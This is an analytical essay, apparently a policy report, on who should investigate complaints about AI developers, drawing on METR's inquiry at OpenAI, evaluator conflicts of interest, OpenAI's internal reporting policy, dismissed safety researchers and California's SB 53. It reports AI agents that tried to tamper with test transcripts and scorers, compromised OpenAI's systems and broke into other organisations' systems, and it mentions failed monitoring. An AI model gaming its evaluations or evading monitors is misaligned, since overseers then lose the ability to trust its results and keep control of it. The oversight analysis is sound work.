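In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous". Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" on social media. The investigators read selected passages themselves but admitted they often had to trust the AI's summaries. They saw no sign that the model had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

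A future inquiry could give a random sample of transcripts to a second model from a different developer and have people read the ones the two models disagree on. The respondent might refuse to let a rival's system process its confidential data. An openly available model running on the respondent's own computers would largely avoid that problem, though it might be less capable.

#### Who controlled the report

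OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public report. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs, 26 August, and the investigators had not seen it in advance.

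The investigators did secure one useful safeguard, a statement at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say otherwise. Although readers cannot see the removed material, they know whether the investigators considered it important.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the problem is real. An investigator who hopes for access to the next case has a reason to be gentle in this one, even if the company never applies any pressure and the investigator refuses payment.

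#### The objections to the terms

One critic of the inquiry came from the investigators' own side. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that the inquiry had covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the limits on access. She said outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

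An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson said that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. OpenAI gave the investigators far more than it had first offered, including over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. The spokesperson did not explain why the company's safeguards and the later attack on its own systems had to be out of scope.

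That omission limits the inquiry's usefulness for a complaint. All seven questions were about the AI agents and the test, and none asked whether OpenAI had acted responsibly. OpenAI's own report, as Forlini describes it, shows that the company's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. OpenAI also concedes there that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If an employee complained that managers had ignored those signals, the METR report could not establish whether that was true. A regulator could still use it as a reliable starting point on what the agents did.

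### The dispute over METR's ties

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to their work. Critics soon argued that METR was too close to Anthropic. They also objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Some of its prominent members regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on several outside evaluators, not only METR, over such ties.

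Much of the personal part of the charge comes from the New York Post. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative site The Blaze, repeats the newspaper's points. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, was once Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student, and several of its staff came from the University of Oxford, which critics call a centre of the movement.

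These points differ greatly in strength. Having studied or worked at Oxford is hardly a tie to Anthropic. Barnes's student connections are evidence of her beliefs, but not of loyalty to the company. Christiano's friendship with Amodei would be a serious problem if Christiano were investigating Anthropic or supervising the people who were.

The Blaze also cites a connection through Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of effective altruist causes. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* confirms that he is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, and that he too once shared a home with Amodei.

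In a post on X that drew nearly five million views, the newsletter author Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two foundations that support METR, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not check his claims. It cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% to a nonprofit. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he gains nothing personally, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation.

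For METR to profit from a rise in Anthropic's value, the nonprofit that holds the shares would have to sell them, the money would have to reach one of METR's funders, and the funder would have to give METR more than it otherwise would have. The last step is the least likely, because one of the two foundations, Good Ventures, already reported $10.1 billion in assets and could fund METR several times over without any money from Anthropic. The funder's attitude is a greater concern. A harsh report that took 10% off Anthropic's value would cost the holder of a 0.8% stake about $770 million, and an evaluator might hesitate to do that to someone close to its main donors. A regulator could find out how close they are by asking METR for a list of its donors and the conditions attached to their gifts.

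In a report quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that houses some developers' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who normally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated. That standard applies to individuals, however, so METR might meet it by assigning people without such ties, if it has enough of them. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff for the job anyway.

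METR's answer also rests on its refusal to take payment from developers and on its published work. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak.

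The reviews show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but not that it is as strict with Anthropic as with other companies. It is also easier to tell a company that its argument needs more work than to accuse it of breaking a promise. A better test would be to remove the developers' names from several safety reports and see whether METR's reviewers and an unconnected group reached similar verdicts.

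The effects of the two parts of the charge also depend on who is being investigated. In an inquiry into Anthropic, friendship with its staff might make an investigator lenient, while a strong belief that AI is dangerous might make him severe. In an inquiry into OpenAI, both would work against the company, because Anthropic is its main rival. A regulator should therefore assess METR separately for each case. The Blaze reports that METR has begun an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Eight weeks is much longer than six days, but personal ties to Anthropic matter more in this investigation than they did in the one at OpenAI.

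### Do published views disqualify an investigator?

A person can hold strong views about AI and still report accurately how many days a test lasted. If regulators excluded everyone who had warned about the technology, in fairness they would also have to exclude everyone who had dismissed the warnings, and few experts would remain. The Yellow Book requires auditors to assess whether their convictions threaten their independence, and that approach is sensible here too.

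A candidate's stated opinion matters more the closer it is to the question in the case. "Advanced AI could kill us all" has little to do with which version of a model Larkfield tested. "Developers always cut their tests short" is closer, and "Larkfield cut its tests short" is the allegation itself. Nobody who has publicly made that allegation, or publicly declared Larkfield innocent, should investigate it. Calling for an inquiry is less serious than predicting its result, so when METR engaged a researcher who had publicly urged an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, that earlier call was a reason for disclosure rather than exclusion.

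Investigators' views matter most where the evidence is ambiguous. Wijk and colleagues reported that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions that also included some other ways of tampering with the scorer gave figures of around 50%. Someone who expects AI systems to deceive people might prefer the higher figure, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might prefer the lower. Wijk and colleagues put the lower figure in the main text and explained the higher one in a footnote, so readers can judge for themselves. Investigators can further reduce the effect of their views by writing down their definitions before anyone looks at the data.

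Disclosure takes little effort and shows readers where to be careful, but it doesn't change the investigator's judgement. Adding investigators with different views can do more. Take the earlier example, in which a complaint has a 43% chance of being true before anyone investigates, and suppose the biased investigator is a firm believer in the dangers of AI. A firm sceptic would confirm 40% of the true complaints and 10% of the false ones, and a neutral investigator would confirm 80% and 20%. All three work separately.

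| Who investigates | True complaints confirmed | False complaints confirmed | Chance that a confirmed complaint is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One believer | 90% | 60% | 53% |
| Three believers, by majority | 97% | 65% | 53% |
| One neutral investigator | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Believer, sceptic and neutral investigator, by majority | 82% | 18% | 78% |
| Believer and sceptic, who must agree | 36% | 6% | 82% |

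Under these invented figures, confirmation by three believers is no more informative than confirmation by one. The mixed panel does slightly better than a single neutral investigator. It is also more practical, because recognising people who disagree is easier than proving that someone is neutral. When a believer and a sceptic both confirm a complaint, it is very probably true, but requiring them to agree would miss nearly two-thirds of the true complaints. A regulator could treat the findings they agree on as the strongest and publish both investigators' reasons where they differ.

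The benefit shrinks if the panel members talk before reaching their own conclusions, or if they all rely on the same AI summaries. It also depends on every member being willing to change their mind, because a sceptic who rejects every complaint only delays the review.

Recusal, or stepping aside, is the right remedy when one committee member has a direct interest and the others can do the work. Stanford University used it in an inquiry into its president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, after a student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reported concerns in November 2022 about altered images in papers he had co-written. The trustees set up a special committee to oversee the inquiry. One member, Felix Baker, had co-founded an investment firm that held about $18 million of shares in Denali Therapeutics, a biotechnology company Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded. Baker left the committee after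 the newspaper drew attention to the holding.

The remaining trustees still sat on the board that employed the president, so they hired a team led by Mark Filip, a former federal judge, who brought in five outside scientists to examine the research. In July 2023 the scientists concluded that Tessier-Lavigne had not falsified data himself, but that other people had manipulated data in several of the papers and that he had not done enough to correct the record. He announced his resignation as president.

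Baker's departure dealt with his financial interest, and the outside scientists dealt with the trustees' closeness to the president. Neither step would have been enough alone. The newspaper that had published the allegations also found the conflict, so a regulator should let complainants and respondents object to a proposed investigator. The regulator should decide objections itself, because a party with a veto could keep rejecting candidates until it got one it liked. Asking candidates about their shareholdings before appointing them would also save time and embarrassment.

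### Assessors who already work inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems. Under Amodei's proposal, which Gyges quotes, teams of these assessors would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, but Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. This objection is stronger than the one about friendships because it would apply equally to an assessor who had never met anyone at Anthropic.

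The independence test gives different results for different assessors. In November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and Anthropic made one with Accenture. Accenture is a large consulting firm with little connection to effective altruism, so it avoids the main complaint about METR, which is that METR has such a connection. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a business partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Anthropic's models. A damning report on Anthropic could therefore harm a product that Accenture helps to sell.

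In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. If Goodfire assessed OpenAI, it would be examining a competitor of one of its shareholders. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI in 2025 on a training method meant to make models less likely to deceive people, so it would face a self-review threat if asked whether that method worked.

With four assessors, OpenAI could assign each question to one with no stake in it. One assessor might also notice what another had missed. But if the company chooses who examines what, it can send the hardest questions to the friendliest assessor, so a regulator or the assessors themselves should divide the work.

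An assessor does a different job from an investigator. In a routine assessment, she examines how safe a developer's systems and practices are now. No one is accused of wrongdoing, and both sides usually benefit from openness. METR, for example, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report and gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control. If a company withholds a document from such a review, the assessor can say that the evidence is incomplete and lower her confidence in the result.

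Investigators have to establish what particular people did on particular dates, so they need the records before anyone can change them. A case may depend entirely on a missing document. Investigators may also have to interview an employee without a manager in the room, give the people they criticise a chance to answer, and decide whether the evidence meets a stated standard of proof. Someone may lose a job because of their report. The trust that helps an assessor get candid answers from staff becomes a problem when one of them is a suspect.

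Suppose Larkfield had an embedded assessor in March who read the test results and raised no objection. The engineer's complaint would imply that she had missed the change of version. If the regulator asked her to investigate, she would be reviewing her own work and would have a reason to conclude that nobody could have noticed it. She might also have promised some of the testers confidentiality so that they would talk frankly about safety.

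She would still be one of the best witnesses in the case. She could explain what Larkfield had shown her, and her notes from March might record which version the company said it was testing. The regulator should require embedded assessors to keep dated notes and hand them over when an investigation begins, except anything that would reveal a confidential source. The developer should not be able to end an assessor's contract for cooperating. OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, and whatever its reasons, an assessor could reasonably want that protection in writing.

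## Inquiries run by the developer or its board

The Larkfield engineer wrote to a regulator, but she could have reported the problem inside Larkfield first, as most companies would prefer. Larkfield, the respondent, would then have been in charge of investigating its own conduct. Such an inquiry can't pass the independence test for outside investigators, but many complaints get no other inquiry.

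### What a company can do that outsiders can't

A company can act faster than a regulator, which would first have to check whether the complaint fell within its powers. If the engineer tells a director on Monday that her team tested the wrong version, Larkfield can start testing the right one on Tuesday.

The company also has better access to the evidence. It owns the logs, can read work messages and can tell employees to attend an interview. METR and Redwood had to visit OpenAI three times before they got most of the records of the Hugging Face attack.

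Confidentiality is the third advantage. A safety inquiry's files may describe an unreleased model or a way around its safeguards, so a leak could help competitors or criminals. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

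OpenAI also argues that evaluating safety concerns takes a lot of context, so the people doing the work are often best placed to discuss them. This is convincing for technical disagreements, such as whether a hacking test is hard enough, but less convincing for whether the company ran a test it had promised, because an outsider can check that in a log.

### An internal report at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). Suppose Larkfield had adopted the same policy and the engineer decided to use it.

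An employee can report misconduct to her manager, human resources, the legal or security teams, or the Compliance department. She can also use the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance question her without learning her name. The company aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. He discusses his findings with human resources and then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action", so the manager helps decide the case, and the investigator may too.

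When someone at OpenAI reports a safety concern, Compliance reviews it with subject experts. They ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are satisfied, they can close the matter. Otherwise they can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

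Suppose the reviewers learned that Larkfield's head of research knew about the version change and approved the release anyway. They could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision, and nobody would have asked whether the safety report misled the public.

OpenAI's executives may have treated a real warning in much this way, though the employees who gave it may not have used the formal procedure. In a letter to Altman, twenty House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the executives heard the warning and made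 a decision, which is all that the safety review checks for.

The engineer may not know which procedure will apply to her complaint. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but lists "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A broken testing promise might therefore get a full investigation only if somebody broke it on purpose, which only an investigation could establish. OpenAI's general definition of misconduct covers any breach of company policy, so Compliance could choose to investigate anyway. A safer rule would require an investigation whenever someone identifies a specific commitment and alleges that the company broke it.

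The procedure is least detailed when the accused is senior. OpenAI checks for conflicts before it assigns a case, and it "may" notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. But the policy has no separate procedure for complaints about the chief executive or Compliance itself. Employees can always go to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The policy's list of these authorities does not include journalists or nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

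### What changed, and what other developers publish

The previous version, which OpenAI (2024) released in October 2024, was only three pages long.

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of AI safety policies | Listed as misconduct | Listed as misconduct if intentional |
| Concerns about launches and research plans | Go to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews safety concerns with experts |
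| The board | Certain kinds of concern go directly to the Audit Committee | The company may notify the Audit Committee, and safety concerns may reach the Safety and Security Committee |
| Feedback to the person reporting | Case by case | Acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days |
| Anonymous reports | Staff may not try to identify the sender | The company cannot use the system's metadata to identify the sender |

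The change in the second row is a clear improvement, because the old procedure sent complaints about a product launch to the people launching the product. The change in the last row is mixed. OpenAI now explains why its software protects anonymous reporters, but the main text no longer forbids staff from trying to identify them. OpenAI should restore that ban, because a manager who recognises the details of a complaint can identify the reporter without metadata.

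The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who speak out from inside AI companies, had criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It still could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department, human resources and the executives, and found no way for an employee to appeal. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do more in practice than it puts in writing.

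OpenAI's policy was still the fullest published by any leading AI developer as of late January 2026. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. Anthropic had published a narrower one, for reports that it had failed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI leaves open what happens when a complaint is about the person who would receive it. Anthropic addressed this problem for one officer only. The October 2024 version of its scaling policy promised a way to take reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, to one or more board members, so that he does not receive complaints about himself.

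AIWI thinks the companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI. It may be right, but nobody outside those companies can check, and job applicants can't find out how the companies would treat a complaint.

### California's rule for internal reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to run an anonymous internal reporting process for "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. A tester like the Larkfield engineer would probably be covered, but an accountant who found the same messages probably would not. OpenAI's policy lets anyone who works there use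 its anonymous line.

The developer must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A chief executive therefore cannot lawfully keep a run of complaints from the board, although the directors might not learn of them for almost three months.

The duty to share a report does not apply to an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing. This exception removes the duty to inform the accused, but it does not expressly forbid anyone to do so or name anyone else to investigate. If the engineer accused Larkfield's chief executive, the company could withhold the quarterly report from him and still give the case to a lawyer who works for him. If she accused the company in general terms, the exception would not apply, and every officer would read her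 complaint.

AIWI interprets the Act as calling for a separate escalation process when a complaint involves senior leaders, and notes that OpenAI's policy does not promise one. It also found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or the annual notice employees should receive about their rights. OpenAI may be doing all of this, but an employee cannot tell from the policy whether to expect a second update after the first 30 days.

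### The review of Sam Altman's removal

The best-known internal inquiry at an AI developer concerned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023 because its members believed he had misled them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had allegedly misled one director into thinking that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner to leave the board. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

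The directors had made the accusation, judged it and imposed the penalty themselves. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. He returned within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, stayed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December to review what had happened.

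OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. It said the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month.

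Taylor and Summers had played no part in the dismissal, so they were better placed to oversee a review than the directors who had accused Altman. But they had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back, and a finding against him could have set off a second staff revolt. A reasonable observer could doubt their independence for these reasons without suspecting them of wrongdoing.

The published conclusion also leaves out findings of fact, which an investigator would normally be expected to report. OpenAI addressed whether Altman's conduct "mandated" removal, which is a question for a decision-maker, but did not say whether he had misled a director about McCauley. The company published a summary instead of a full report by the lawyers, so readers could not learn which of Sutskever's 20 examples the lawyers had examined or how many were true.

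According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Anyone with evidence against Altman had an unusually strong reason to want confidentiality, because 95% of the staff had publicly sided with him. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff along with the review's results, too late for employees to use it during the review.

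The directors who had accused Altman rightly became witnesses. But Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats before the review began, so they no longer had any right to see the evidence or the findings. After OpenAI announced the outcome, they issued a statement condemning "deception, manipulation" and resistance to oversight. The committee could have let them correct factual errors in a draft and published their objections with the result, while leaving the decision to others.

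### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who were the accused in an inquiry into a leak. They had also been raising safety concerns inside the company, which made them complainants in a second dispute.

That second dispute was about chains of thought, the intermediate steps that many AI models write out before they answer. Researchers read these steps to find out why a model acted as it did. The three worried that new designs would let models write down less of their reasoning. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. He told the Wall Street Journal, in the article the Hindustan Times carried, that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, and that he had removed company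 secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

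The researchers later explained themselves in an open letter to OpenAI's leadership on 8 October, and the company did so in a public reply the next day.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, in a "pattern of misconduct" | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company |
| Did they have permission for their outside contacts? | It had not approved the use of Signal | They coordinated these contacts with board members and top executives |
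| What reason did OpenAI give them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | Korbak: how he communicated with METR. Balesni: speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang: her access to an executive's email |
| Did their safety concerns play a part? | No | Korbak and Balesni believe so |

The phrase "pattern of misconduct" comes from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes Balesni's account of what OpenAI told him, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* includes the claim about board members and executives.

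OpenAI's position has more support than its brief statements suggest. Its January policy already listed the use of unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct, so the company did not invent the rule for this case. Disappearing messages also destroy the evidence of what an employee sent, so a company that suspects a leak of its model designs cannot check an innocent explanation. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private. An employer can have sound reasons for keeping such matters private, including the privacy of the people it dismissed.

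The same reticence prevents outsiders from testing the claim. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. It is especially unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal are closer than they first appear. He says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", so managers may have objected to his use of Signal rather than to his dealing with METR. Korbak believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. He had also argued internally that METR was getting too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to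 keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. A reviewer would need to know whether anyone who opposed him in that argument took part in the decision to dismiss him.

Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A reviewer should take that possibility as seriously as retaliation or a justified dismissal.

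The leak inquiry has had no clear public outcome. The three researchers and Greenblatt all deny having been The Information's source. The Journal's reporters did not say that OpenAI had found the source, and in its statement of 9 October the company accused the researchers of mishandling information but not of that leak. An investigator looking for one offence may legitimately discover another. The accused should then receive the new allegation in writing and have a chance to answer it before anyone decides on a penalty.

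OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The company could cite his case to show that it enforces its rules consistently, and Wang could cite it to support her claim that the three "were not the first to be pushed out". Without the evidence from both inquiries, his case doesn't support one side more than the other.

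In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. The questions are sensible, but a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to produce its files.

### What a board can do

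A board can keep management from choosing the investigator by adopting a standing rule that sends any complaint about an officer, and any specific claim that the company broke its own safety framework, directly to a committee of non-executive directors. The committee would hire the investigator, and only it could end the inquiry or narrow its scope. The board should adopt the rule before a complaint arises, because executives who are already under suspicion will want a say in who investigates.

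Directors can also be witnesses. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a member of OpenAI's board, so that director may know whether the company had approved Balesni's contact with Greenblatt. Anyone reviewing the dismissals should interview the director, who should not help judge the dismissals. If too many directors are witnesses, or if the complaint is about the board itself, the company needs an outsider to run the inquiry.

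Secrecy is harder to deal with because lawyers often run internal inquiries. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, including employee interviews they needed to give legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so an interviewed employee cannot release the lawyers' record of the interview. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a court or regulator can still demand the server logs. AIWI points out that OpenAI has not promised to refrain from claiming privilege over how it handles internal reports, which could weaken an employee's later retaliation suit.

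Companies have a legitimate reason to use the privilege, because if they publish their lawyers' report, people who are suing them may be able to obtain some of the documents behind it. A board can reduce that risk by asking for a factual report to publish and separate legal advice to keep private. Stanford's trustees published their scientists' findings about the university's president. Where secrets make full publication impossible, the investigator could at least confirm that the company's summary is fair, as METR and Redwood did when they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they disclosed. The board should also insist on a written version for its own files, because later directors will have nothing to check if the lawyers give their findings only orally.

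Employees' fear is the problem a board is most likely to underestimate, because frightened employees do not report their fear. The Hans India quotes Wang as worrying that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Research that AIWI cites found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. An internal channel therefore does not guarantee safety, but the figure is not evidence that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator. If 95% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, for example, they would be underrepresented among the retaliation cases.

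OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors may add to the problem. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but an employee who risks speaking may never see her account published, particularly if no document supports it.

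Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which are the easiest thing for a board to provide. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. A good rule would also name the approved app, require a record of the messages and identify someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day. Employees who followed the rule could prove they had permission, and the company could identify the exact breach if it dismissed someone for breaking it.

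The board could require a director to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside investigator. The director would want written reasons and a comparison with other employees who did what the person is being dismissed for. Suppose 40 people at Larkfield had used an unapproved app to contact outsiders, and ten of them had raised safety concerns. Larkfield dismisses three people, all from those ten. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of this would be 120 in 9,880, or about 1.2%. The result would not prove retaliation, because those three might have sent more sensitive material than the others, but the director should ask Larkfield to show that they did. If Larkfield had inspected only the phones of people who had raised concerns, the director would have nobody to compare them with and should ask who chose the phones.

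OpenAI's board could still do much of this for the three researchers. It could appoint an outside reviewer to read the leak inquiry's files and interview the people who made the decision. The reviewer could give each researcher written findings and, if that researcher agreed, publish them without trade secrets. With that agreement, OpenAI would no longer need to withhold its reasons to protect the researcher's privacy.

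## Public authorities that act on complaints about AI developers

The Larkfield engineer wrote to a state regulator. A real engineer in her position would have to choose among several authorities that differ in whose complaints they accept and what they can demand from a company. Public authorities, unlike invited evaluators, can compel an unwilling developer to hand over records, but they don't always use that power. In the AI cases of 2024 to 2026, most of the public evidence came from complainants, journalists or the developers.

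### California's safety law

SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which requires large developers to run an internal reporting channel, also imposes legal duties concerning their safety frameworks. Most of these duties apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework, comply with it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about complying.

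Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially. But few complaints would qualify, because the incident must involve one of the following:

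- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

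Larkfield's test of the wrong version is none of these. Even when a report qualifies, the office "shall" review it if it comes from a developer but only "may" review it if it comes from the public. This discretion helps the office cope with large numbers of unfounded reports, but it also lets it leave every public report unreviewed. Requiring the office to record its reasons for each refusal, as research institutions must, would be an easy remedy.

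Complaints that a developer has violated its safety framework should go to the attorney general. SB 53 would probably protect the engineer if she reasonably believed that Larkfield had broken the law and told the attorney general so. If she sued over retaliation, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to Larkfield's action against her. Larkfield would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A watchdog group can also write to the attorney general, but SB 53 gives it no formal complaint procedure or right to a reply.

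SB 53 gives California's attorney general no new power to inspect a developer's systems, so he has to rely on his general power to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. Only he can sue for the law's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. He therefore both investigates and accuses developers, but a court has to impose the penalty.

The public will see little of this, because incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the two offices must publish only anonymised annual summaries. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics think the law falls short however well the state enforces it, partly because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination. By August 2026 OpenAI, one of the regulated companies, also wanted a tougher law, though it had opposed an earlier bill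 that the governor vetoed in 2024 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

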